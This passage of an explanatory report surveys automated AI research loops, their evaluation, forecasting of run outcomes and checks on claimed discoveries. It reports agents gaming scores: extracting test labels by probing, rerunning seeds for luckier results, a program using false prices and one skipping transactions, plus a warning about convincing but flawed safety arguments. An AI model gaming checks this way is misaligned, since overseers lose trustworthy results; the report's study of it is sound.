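A loop needs a saved copy of the weights to restore an earlier version of the model exactly, because reversing an update arithmetically can leave rounding errors. Beck and colleagues removed their random changes by subtracting them, which was faster than reloading the model but introduced such errors. LoRA adapters are much smaller than the full model, so a loop can save one after every update.

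Restoring earlier weights leaves the archive unchanged, so it may still contain candidates from the version that the supervisor rejected, and these would appear in the restored model's prompts. To find them, the loop has to record which version produced each candidate. ScienceBuddy keeps this kind of record for each scaffold edit, listing the parent, the model and environment versions, the test conditions, and whether the edit was accepted or rejected.

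If the only goal is to find one good program, the supervisor can delete the trained weights when the run ends, because other people can test the program without the model that wrote it.

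## Running a loop on research that has no cheap test

The loops described so far had tests that could score a candidate within minutes or, at worst, hours. Many research questions have no such test. An experiment on animals can take weeks and still leave several explanations open. No program can measure whether a research paper is good, so somebody has to judge it.

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a review that has not yet been peer reviewed, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) contrast biomedical loops with those in mathematics and program search. Loops in mathematics and program search can easily generate and check huge numbers of candidates, while a biomedical loop has to learn from a few very noisy results that arrive late. They suggest that scientists choose which experiments to run, while the AI keeps reviewing its hypotheses against the results and records which hypothesis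 led to each result.

### Slow tests and weak evidence

ShinkaEvolve needed 150 proposals to match the best circle packings. If each test took three days and each proposal depended on the previous result, 150 proposals would take 450 days. Running 50 tests at once would reduce this to nine days, but the model could then learn from earlier results only twice, so the loop would be much closer to independent sampling.

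A partly informative result causes a different problem. Suppose a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true, and an experiment gives a false positive 5% of the time. How much the result should change the 30% estimate depends on how often the experiment detects a real effect.

| Experiment | Detects a real effect | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
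| Large | 80% of the time | 87% | 8% |
| Small | 20% of the time | 63% | 27% |

A negative result from the large experiment is a good reason to move on, but one from the small experiment is almost no evidence against the idea. A loop that treats every negative result as a failed candidate would drop the idea in both cases.

### Where judgement replaces measurement

A research loop usually has six steps. Each has some parts that code or a person can check against a fixed standard, and some that depend on the model's judgement.

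| Step | What a check can settle | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether suitable data exist | Whether the answer would matter |
| Literature | Whether a cited paper supports a statement | Which papers are relevant, and whether an idea is new |
| Experiment | Whether the code runs within the budget | Whether the design can answer the question |
| Analysis | Whether a calculation is reproducible | What the result means |
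| Write-up | Whether the numbers match the logs | How much to claim |
| Review | Whether the paper follows the format rules | Whether to stop, revise or start again |

A run of Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, shows how the two mix. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe giving the system measurements of molecules in the brains of three groups of mice and asking which chemical changes might explain why cooling protects the brain from injury.

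Kosmos compared the groups and found the largest changes in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It found in the literature that cells recycle nucleotides to save energy when cold or short of oxygen. It then tested a rival explanation, that the brain was making nucleotides from scratch, and ruled it out after finding no strong correlation between nucleotides and their raw materials.

The main finding agreed with an unpublished human analysis of the same data, and nine of the top 15 molecules were the same. However, the data recorded the amount of each molecule at a single moment, and ruling out new production requires measurements over time. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this conclusion isn't definitive. The correlation was calculated correctly, so rerunning the code would not have revealed the problem.

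### The AI Scientist, AI co-scientist and Kosmos

Three well-known systems get their feedback from different places, which leaves people with different jobs.

| System | Feedback during a run | What people do | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist and its successor, v2 | Computational experiments and reviews by a model | The first version needs code templates; v2 doesn't | One of three v2 papers scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold |
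| Google's AI co-scientist | Its own repeated reasoning | Run and analyse the experiments | Depends on those experiments |
| Kosmos | Analyses of one dataset and published papers | Supply the question and the dataset | Experts supported 79.4% of 102 statements |

Sakana AI's AI Scientist works only on machine learning, where it can run experiments itself. Kosmos covers many fields but cannot collect new data. It runs for up to 12 hours and, according to Mitchener and colleagues, completes eight times as many iterations as earlier systems, including the AI Scientist. In each round, Kosmos launches up to ten literature searches and analyses and saves their results in a shared record, called a world model, for use in the next round.

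To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked scientists to check them without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The scientists supported 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis (47 of 55), 82.1% of those based on literature (23 of 28), and 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation (11 of 19). With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The result is still worrying, because interpretations are the hardest part of a report for a reader to verify by rerunning code.

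Mitchener and colleagues also estimate that a Kosmos run does about four months of expert work. They assume an expert would need 15 minutes for each of 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 analyses, which comes to 707 hours. This measures how much work Kosmos did, but a human expert would probably read far fewer papers to answer the same question.

The AI Scientist-v2's workshop result is also hard to interpret because peer review at AI conferences is very inconsistent, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. All three v2 submissions are on record, but three are too few to estimate a success rate.

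### Three studies of AI doing AI research

AI research is convenient for studying these loops because agents can run the experiments on a computer. Two studies from Anthropic each reduced a research problem to a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Kirgis and colleagues kept the research question open-ended and had human experts judge the resulting papers.

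| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Nine, using Claude Opus 4.6 | Five per behaviour, using Claude Opus 4.8 | One lead agent per paper, using Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Time | Five days, 800 agent-hours in total | Up to 48 hours | Six days |
| Feedback | Score on a test set | Scores on three to five benchmarks | Reviews written by models |
| Human comparison | Two researchers, seven days | 28 researchers, up to eight hours each | The original authors judged the papers |
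| Result | 0.97, against 0.23 for the researchers | Agents ahead on all seven behaviours compared | Both papers rejected |

### Weak-to-strong supervision

In the first study, a model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled data for one with 4 billion. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

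A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The agents' best method reached 0.97 at a total cost of about $18,000.

The human figure of 0.23 comes from two of the researchers, who spent a week tuning four published methods. At eight hours a day, that is 112 hours of work, compared with 800 for the agents, which could also invent new methods. The agents made rapid progress on a well-defined problem, but the result doesn't show how they would compare with people given the same task and time.

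The agents could also submit predictions on the test set as often as they liked, which a test should not normally allow. Some used this to extract the correct answers by changing the label for a single example and seeing whether the score rose. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these exploits, and when they fixed them, the agents found new ones.

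Two further tests suggest how much of the gain was real. On new datasets, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, according to an Anthropic summary quoted by Import AI (2026). Wen and colleagues then tried another of the top methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. The method improved the result by half a point, within the noise. They suspect they adapted it poorly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were found on.

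Wen and colleagues also observed during development that agents did better without a fixed workflow, though they describe this finding as preliminary. An evolutionary search uses only an idea's score, so it may abandon an idea that scored badly. An agent can read the training logs, find that a setting caused the failure, and try again. Getting more information from each test is especially useful when tests are slow.

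### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues made their problem testable by working with small models. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score it closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero, so an agent cannot succeed by specializing in the easiest one. The evaluator also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

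For all ten behaviours, the agents' highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are stronger evidence that the methods work than high scores on the original benchmarks.

The comparison with people is weaker. The 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, and Chen and colleagues implemented and tested them. The researchers never saw any results, so they could not revise their ideas. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is too high on average. Chen and colleagues therefore say they "do not treat this as a direct comparison". The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, so much of their advantage may have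 come from being able to try again.

Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Wen and colleagues, however, had found that giving each agent a different broad direction helped a lot. The studies differ in several ways, but one possible reason for the different results is that Chen's agents all started with a detailed literature survey, which may already have supplied enough ideas.

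In a separate early test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had optimized for this audit, so the result is weak evidence about behaviours outside it.

Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None became a reported method. They warn that a more determined agent could be harder to catch.

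*Athanor* (2026) describes a similar success in general post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. In 104 hours, four agents raised a small model's score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 scored by the developer's own version. The agents combined known methods and fixed the problems they found through measurement.

All of these problems came with a score that agents could get quickly. Some harmful behaviours may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and Chen and colleagues expect research on them to move more slowly. If research on making models more capable has quicker tests, it could get ahead of this safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when work has no clear test, an agent could produce a convincing safety argument with a serious error that neither people nor other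 agents notice. Developers could then trust a system that isn't safe.

### Open questions and rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on research where they have to decide what would count as an answer. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tables was built to handle. The agents could not find the answers online. They had $3,000 to spend on model calls and a separate budget for computing.

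The agents did all the engineering. They rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

The original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. The agents abandoned these ideas after negative results on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. As in the example above, such results are weak evidence, but the agents treated them as decisive. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

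Reviews did not correct this. Models read the drafts many times and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they listed serious objections alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that the evidence doesn't show that models can recognize good research before they can produce it. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

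They found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up their more exciting claims when the data didn't support them, and they reported negative results honestly. In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, agents repeatedly exploited the scoring. One likely reason for the difference is that a paper has no automatic score to exploit, although different tasks and models could also explain the difference.

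A second run on the question about tables used GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. It failed in much the same way, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days instead of leaving most of it unused. It also improved on the first run by finding and using a real dataset.

Two papers are a small sample, and the judges knew that an AI had written them. The judges had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team publicly doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. The team has released the expert reviews and much of the record so that others can check its interpretation.

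### What the laboratories report

AI companies also run such loops on their own models. Their figures come from internal data that outsiders cannot check.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also reported 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work people hand over. It doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

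Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems is speeding up the company's work, but that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Merging more code does not necessarily mean making more progress.

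According to GoogleWatchBlog's German report *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst*, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in November 2026 that agents directly control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini and use it to run experiments on their own. He expects their share to grow, but said that no fully automatic process produces the next Gemini. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports from a separate interview that Google intends to keep human oversight.

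These reports measure different things: work delegated, code merged and computing power controlled. All three could rise without the next model arriving much sooner, for example if agents ran many experiments from which the researchers learned little.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask what it would take for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or more computing power. In their model, better AI makes research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make AI better. Progress accelerates by itself if

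(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The third is the best measured. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, by about 4.5 points.

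Ideas also become harder to find. The paper's figures imply that after each doubling of efficiency, research effort has to roughly double to keep progress at the same rate. The improved AI can supply that extra effort only if each point on the index makes research about 15% more productive, since 4.5 points would then nearly double productivity. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 9%, which would multiply research effort by only about 1.5, so progress would slow unless companies added more people or computing power.

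They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. They stress that this estimate is rough, because it relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity and they found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. The effect seems to be growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Average productivity can hide large differences between kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that is easy to test, such as making a model run faster, than with work that is hard to test, such as choosing a new architecture. This could produce a burst of progress that then runs out. Suppose that training a model has two necessary parts, each using half the computing power. If AI makes the easily tested part ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls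 to 55% of what it was, which makes training about 1.8 times as efficient. Even unlimited improvement to that part could not more than double the efficiency of training.

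## Predicting what a run will yield

Someone planning a run may want to predict the final score, when the run will reach it, which program will produce it, and what side effects will occur. Predicting one of these correctly helps little in predicting the others. Ten runs can reach the same score with ten different programs, and the score does not measure side effects, so a supervisor has to monitor those separately.

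### The best of several runs

Let F(s) be the chance that one run ends with a score below s. If n runs are independent and use the same settings, the chance that at least one of them reaches s is

P(best ≥ s) = 1 − F(s)ⁿ

F is hard to estimate from a few runs. In the experiment by Gideoni and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve without expert hints matched its published circle-packing score in one of three runs. Setting F to 2/3 gives a 70% chance of at least one success in three more runs. But the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends from about 1% to 91%, so that chance could be anything from 2.5% to 99.9%, a range too wide to be of much use. Ten successes in 30 runs would give the same estimated rate but narrow the range to between 43% and 89%.

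Predicting how often runs will reach a score that none has reached so far is harder still, because even 40 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 7%.

Published results rarely include enough information for this calculation. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that for most systems, the only published result is the best of an unspecified number of runs. FunSearch is an exception, with 4 successes in 140 runs. At that rate, ten runs have a 25% chance of at least one success, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 104 runs.

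The number of runs needed for a forecast depends on the task. Xing and colleagues ran a loop ten times per task, always editing the best program so far. Each run used the small model Qwen3-8B and 512 model calls. Scores are given as a share of the best published result. Circle packing averaged 0.9985, and the reported standard error implies that individual runs differed by only about 0.002, so one run is a good guide to the next. The Heilbronn problem averaged 0.678 with a standard deviation of about 0.23, which makes a single run a poor guide.

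An average can also describe a result that never occurs. Ellis and Castro (2026), in *Don't gamble, GAMBLe*, recorded more than 760 runs on three difficult programming problems. One problem was to pack shapes made of joined squares into a small rectangle. Some of the final scores clustered around 44 and 72, so their mean of 58 matched no actual run. In such a case, estimating how often a run ends in each cluster is more useful.

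The spread also depended on the combination of model and search method. With GPT-OSS-20B, runs ended near 44 under all three search methods. GPT-5.4 scored zero in 8 of 11 runs with AdaEvolve, but never with EvoX, a system that changes its own selection rule during a run. On another problem, which asks for a palindromic route through a grid, the evaluator gave no credit for nearly valid routes, so all 286 runs scored zero, a predictable but useless result.

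### When the best score arrives

In May 2026, Pelleriti and colleagues published their 121 runs as a dataset called EvoTrace. It covers OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA (a system in which written lessons guide the edits), with five models and 16 tasks. Six tasks are mathematical, and the other ten come from programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder.

The median run found its best program about three-quarters of the way through its 100 rounds on the mathematical tasks and about halfway through on the contest problems. Runs usually improved in a sudden jump, followed by a long stretch without improvement.

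Chance alone would also put the best candidate halfway through a run on average. If every candidate were an independent draw from the same distribution, the best one would be equally likely to appear in any round. The contest runs may not have worked this way, but their timing is no evidence of steady progress. The later figure for mathematics suggests that many of those runs were still improving when they ended. It does not show that the best program generally arrives at round 75.

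Part of each run repeated old work. In the median run, about 30% of the lines added by edits had been deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, an edit changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. A few rounds later another edit restored the old value, and the loop then deleted and restored it again. The share of restored lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Some rise is expected because the stock of deleted lines keeps growing. The 30% may also overstate exact repetition, because an appendix describes a broader count that includes lines with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing.

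Much of the late progress on mathematical tasks came from adjusting numbers, which a conventional algorithm can do. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and asked a model to pick up to eight numerical settings in each. They then tuned these settings with Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical estimate of how the settings affect the score and uses it to choose the next trial. Each program got 24 trials.

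| Comparison | Programs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With the program's own score | 36 | 22 improved, 8 stayed the same, 6 got worse |
| With the final best score of its run | 15 | 13 matched or beat it |

In the most extreme case, a Heilbronn run reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886. The loop still has to find a program worth tuning, but once it has, a few dozen tuning evaluations may achieve as much as the remaining rounds, without further proposals from the model.

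### Which program produces it

Pelleriti and colleagues wrote EvoReplay, software that can resend a saved prompt, to test whether a breakthrough would happen again. They chose 36 rounds in which a run had found a new best program and replayed each prompt ten times. Nearly all the replies were valid programs that differed from the original. The median replay's score was 76% of the original program's.

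Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gain in score is broadly reproducible even though the program is not. The 76% ratio doesn't quite support this, because it compares whole scores rather than gains. In circle packing, 76% of the 2.63 score is 2.00, which is worse than a plain five-by-five grid. A replay with that score has lost the breakthrough's gain and probably scores below the parent program as well. Results also varied widely between cases. Replies to one circle-packing prompt matched the original score almost exactly, while half of the replies to another failed evaluation.

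An edit's type weakly predicts whether it will raise the score. A model sorted every edit in EvoTrace into nine overlapping types, of which changes to numerical settings were the most common. Edits that added or removed an external software library had 3.58 times the odds of raising the score, compared with 1.61 for edits that made code more efficient and 1.55 for changes to the basic approach. The model's labels mostly agreed with a person's on a sample of 200 edits, except for external libraries, so the 3.58 figure is the least reliable.

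A winning program may also do worse on new test cases. The contest problems have public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which determine the real ranking. Of the 30 results that Pelleriti and colleagues rescored, nine improved on the private tests, nine got worse despite a higher public score, and twelve did not change. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points over its starting program while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610, a difference that a forecast of the public score would have missed.

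### More runs or longer runs

A budget of 8,000 proposals allows 40 runs of 200 rounds or 200 runs of 40 rounds. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared such divisions without running each one separately. They made 40 runs of 200 rounds for each combination of five tasks and three search methods, then calculated what smaller sets of shorter runs would have achieved.

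For a given number of rounds, let m₁ ≤ m₂ ≤ … ≤ m₄₀ be the best scores of the 40 runs in ascending order. The expected best of k runs drawn at random is

E = Σⱼ mⱼ × C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(40, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that run j is the best of the k chosen. With k = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. With k = 40, it gives the highest score observed.

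The best method sometimes depended on the number of runs:

| Task | Method | One run | Best of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | EvoX | 2.6141 | 2.6360 |
| | AdaEvolve | 2.6137 | 2.6358 |
| | OpenEvolve | 2.5472 | 2.6234 |
| Heilbronn triangle | EvoX | 0.02955 | 0.03523 |
| | AdaEvolve | 0.03039 | 0.03498 |
| | OpenEvolve | 0.02931 | 0.03388 |
| Cloud data transfer | EvoX | 0.00119 | 0.00182 |
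| | AdaEvolve | 0.00150 | 0.00159 |
| | OpenEvolve | 0.00133 | 0.00152 |

EvoX went from last place to first on the cloud task, but an exploit may explain part of that rise, which would weaken it as evidence for doing many runs. In their comparison by tokens, Oved and colleagues found that EvoX's top-scoring program on this task used false prices. The reversal on Heilbronn is more trustworthy because the evaluator validates its output, but EvoX's final lead over AdaEvolve is less than 1%. Each figure for 40 runs also depends on a single program, so another 40 runs could produce a different order.

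The best division of a smaller budget varied too. Oved and colleagues calculated that, with 800 proposals for the task of serving language models, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 rounds. The choice made little difference on this task, where going from one run to 40 raised either method's expected score by less than 0.1%.

For transaction scheduling, the calculation gave 40 rounds as the point to stop AdaEvolve's runs. But two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs had found the exploit that skips nearly all the transactions, so that number probably reflects how soon the exploit appeared rather than how long a useful search takes.

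On the cloud task, the best division of the budget was similar for all three methods, with 5 to 7 runs of 114 to 162 rounds each for the smaller budget. Oved and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet predict the best division without trying many. They advise making several runs and reporting results for a range of budgets.

### Do fitted curves forecast?

A formula fitted to small runs would be very useful if it also predicted large ones. Xing and colleagues fitted one to loops that make N edits of the best program in each of T rounds:

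log(1 − V) = β₀ + a·log T + b·log N + c·log T·log N

Here V is the average best score as a share of the published record, so 1 − V is the remaining gap. The numbers β₀, a, b and c differ for every combination of model and task. For circle packing with Qwen3-8B, a is −0.602. With one edit per round, each doubling of the number of rounds therefore multiplies the gap by 2^(−0.602), or about 0.66.

The last term shows whether rounds and edits per round work better together. It was close to zero for circle packing, where many ways of splitting the budget gave similar scores. On the problem of spacing 16 points evenly, it was clearly negative for the two larger Qwen models that Xing and colleagues tested in full, and a balance between rounds and edits per round worked best.

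The formula accounted for 72% to 92% of the variation in the data used to fit it, but this does not show that it can forecast. Xing and colleagues fitted it only to settings with an average score below 0.97, so their higher scores allow a simple test. The table compares the smallest gap the formula predicts for circle packing with 512 calls, across all ways of dividing the calls, with the gap they measured.

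| Model | Smallest predicted gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.022 | 0.0015 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.036 | 0.020 |

Both predictions are too pessimistic, the first by a factor of about fifteen and the second by a factor of nearly two. A smooth curve is bad at predicting sudden jumps, such as when the model first tries a standard numerical optimizer. On a task where runs get stuck, the predictions could be too optimistic instead. Xing and colleagues call the fit "a descriptive summary, not a predictive law".

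### What early scores reveal

A run's own progress might be a better guide than a general formula, but Ellis and Castro prove that the best score so far cannot, in general, determine what happens next. For example, two circle-packing runs might both have reached a score of 2.60, one with an archive of only grid variations and the other with an archive that also includes a promising hexagonal layout. The loops build different prompts from these archives, so their chances of improving differ despite the equal scores. The proof assumes that prompts depend on earlier candidates, that the model's output changes with the prompt, and that the evaluator can detect the change.

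The score partway through a run can still help predict the final score. Gupta and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two for each of their twelve model-problem pairs. After 10% of a run, the correlation ranged from 0 to 0.47. At the halfway point, it was above 0.70 for eleven pairs and 0.65 for the twelfth.

Early scores give some information about the final best score, but less than these correlations suggest, because the final best score includes everything found in the first half. If all candidates in all runs were independent draws from one distribution, the expected correlation would already be 0.14 after 10% of the run and 0.60 at halfway.

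Gupta and colleagues' method of stopping weak runs early gives a more practical test. They simulated it by resampling their recorded runs. The best schedule started twelve runs with different selection rules, kept five after a quarter of the rounds, two after half, and one after three-quarters. Its cost was

(12 + 5 + 2 + 1) × 1/4 = 5 full runs.

| Use of the same budget | Average score |
|---|---|
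| Twelve runs, stopping the weakest in stages | 85.75% |
| Five runs with different rules, all completed | 84.54% |
| Five runs of the simple rule that edits the best program | 84.35% |
| Five runs of one rule chosen at random | 82.49% |

The staged schedule scores only 1.2 points higher than completing five different runs, but that gain comes from using early scores, since both versions draw on the same selection rules. For Qwen3-4B on the Heilbronn problem, however, the staged schedule averaged 52.4%, lower than the 56.1% average for five complete runs of the simple rule.

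The alternative would be to pick the best rule in advance, but the study shows that this can be misleading. The best of the 30 versions chose a random parent 20% of the time. Tested on its own, its advantage over the simple rule looked statistically significant (p = 0.023). Correcting for the number of versions tested raised p to 0.678, so an advantage this large could easily be luck.

After every model call, Xing and colleagues use a bandit algorithm to choose which of ten open runs gets the next call. (ShinkaEvolve uses a bandit algorithm to choose models.) On the Heilbronn problem with Qwen3-8B, the best version of their method averaged 0.874, compared with 0.715 when the ten runs took turns. The standard errors were 0.17 and 0.05, so the size of this advantage is very uncertain.

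### When to stop

These results suggest a procedure for deciding whether to continue. The choice of five runs in the first step is a matter of judgement.

1. Make at least five runs with identical settings, and check each winner for exploits.
2. Plot the best verified score of each run against the tokens it has used. Note how much the last doubling of tokens added.
3. Take a program from the middle of the best run and tune its numerical settings with about 24 trials.
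4. Use the results to decide what to do next.

| What the results look like | What to do |
|---|---|
| The tuned program matches the final best | Stop extending this run |
| Final scores differ widely between runs | Start new runs |
| Most runs are still improving | Extend them |
| All runs level off at the same score | Change the selection rule, then the model |
| Good and bad programs get the same score | Rewrite the evaluator |

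The last three rows follow Ellis and Castro, who classify a loop by what limits it. If changing the selection rule makes no difference, the loop is probably near the limit of what its model can do, and more rounds would be wasted.

Suppose that five circle-packing runs of 100 rounds end at 2.541, 2.602, 2.618, 2.634 and 2.635. Each uses about 2.2 million tokens, which was typical in EvoTrace. In the best run, the second half of the tokens raised the score by only 0.0003, while tuning the program from round 50 raises its score by 0.0005. Extending this run is therefore a poor use of the remaining budget. New runs are a better use because the final scores vary widely, but whether they are worth running depends on the target. If the target is 2.636, all five runs have failed to reach it, which is still compatible with a success rate as high as 45%.

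## Checking a claimed discovery

If one of the new runs reaches 2.636, the five checks below help decide whether it has discovered anything. Doing them in order saves work, because a result that turns out to be wrong doesn't need a literature search.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | The result meets the stated conditions | Whether those conditions describe the intended problem |
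| Is it new? | A search found no earlier version | Whether one exists elsewhere, or in the model's training data |
| Does it work on new cases? | The program handles unseen inputs of the same kind | Whether it handles other kinds |
| Did the loop cause it? | How much the loop added to the formulation, hints and tuning | Whether another run would succeed |
| Does it matter in use? | What it saves in one real setting | What it would save elsewhere |

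### Is it correct?

AlphaEvolve's algorithm for 4 × 4 matrices forms 48 products. Each one multiplies a weighted sum of the first matrix's entries by a weighted sum of the second's, and every entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the products. If u, v and w are the weights, the algorithm is correct when

Σᵣ uᵣ(i, j) · vᵣ(k, l) · wᵣ(m, n) = 1 if j = k, i = m and l = n, and 0 otherwise

for all values of the six indices from 1 to 4. A computer can check these 4⁶ = 4,096 conditions, the Brent equations, exactly. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, in *alphaevolve results*, provide a notebook of AlphaEvolve's record-beating mathematical results that anyone can run. The repository omits AlphaEvolve's own code, so outsiders can check the results but cannot repeat the search.

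A claim about infinitely many cases needs a proof. Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One was to find small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in finite spaces with p points along each axis, for a prime p. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve wrote a general construction, a second AI system proved a formula for its size, and a third translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for the third system to translate. The formula was also only approximate, so comparing it with computed sizes could not confirm it. The mathematicians therefore checked the proof by hand.

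Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper and that the assumptions are acceptable.

### Is it new?

The ordinary way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven, so applying it first to 2 × 2 blocks and then within them takes 7 × 7 = 49. An earlier AI system got down to 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's announcement in May 2025 claimed an improvement from 49 to 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The count applies to methods that never swap the order of two factors, so they still work when each entry is a block of a larger matrix.

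AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to find a 48-multiplication algorithm. *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* (Kaporin, 2024), submitted in March of that year, reported one. Kaporin solved the equations numerically, and the paper's reference list describes a check of the scheme as exact "up to the floating point tolerance". The check is strong evidence for an exact solution but does not prove that one exists.

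A month after AlphaEvolve's announcement, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic converted its algorithm into an equivalent one that uses only rational numbers (*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, 2025). The new version works in any number system that allows division by 2, including the real numbers. The same researchers report that Kaporin's scheme cannot be converted in this way (*A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, 2026), citing *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) for the proof. AlphaEvolve therefore found a different and more widely usable algorithm, but calling it the first improvement in 56 years overlooks Kaporin's scheme.

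Georgiev and colleagues report that, in the 67-problem trial, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. Their summary gives no exact counts, and any count would depend on how to treat problems with many versions, such as one for each dimension. For an earlier set of more than 50 problems, AlphaEvolve's developers reported that it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%, which leaves about 5% where it fell short.

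Some of the improvements were small. The best published bound for three-dimensional Kakeya sets was ¼p³ + ⅞p² plus a term of order p. For about half of all primes, AlphaEvolve's construction gives ¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛, so the two leading terms are unchanged. Its four-dimensional construction was mostly the same as a published one, although nobody had given it that paper. The model may have learned the idea in training or worked it out independently.

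A correct solution can also be mistaken for a new one. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution.

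### Does it work on new cases?

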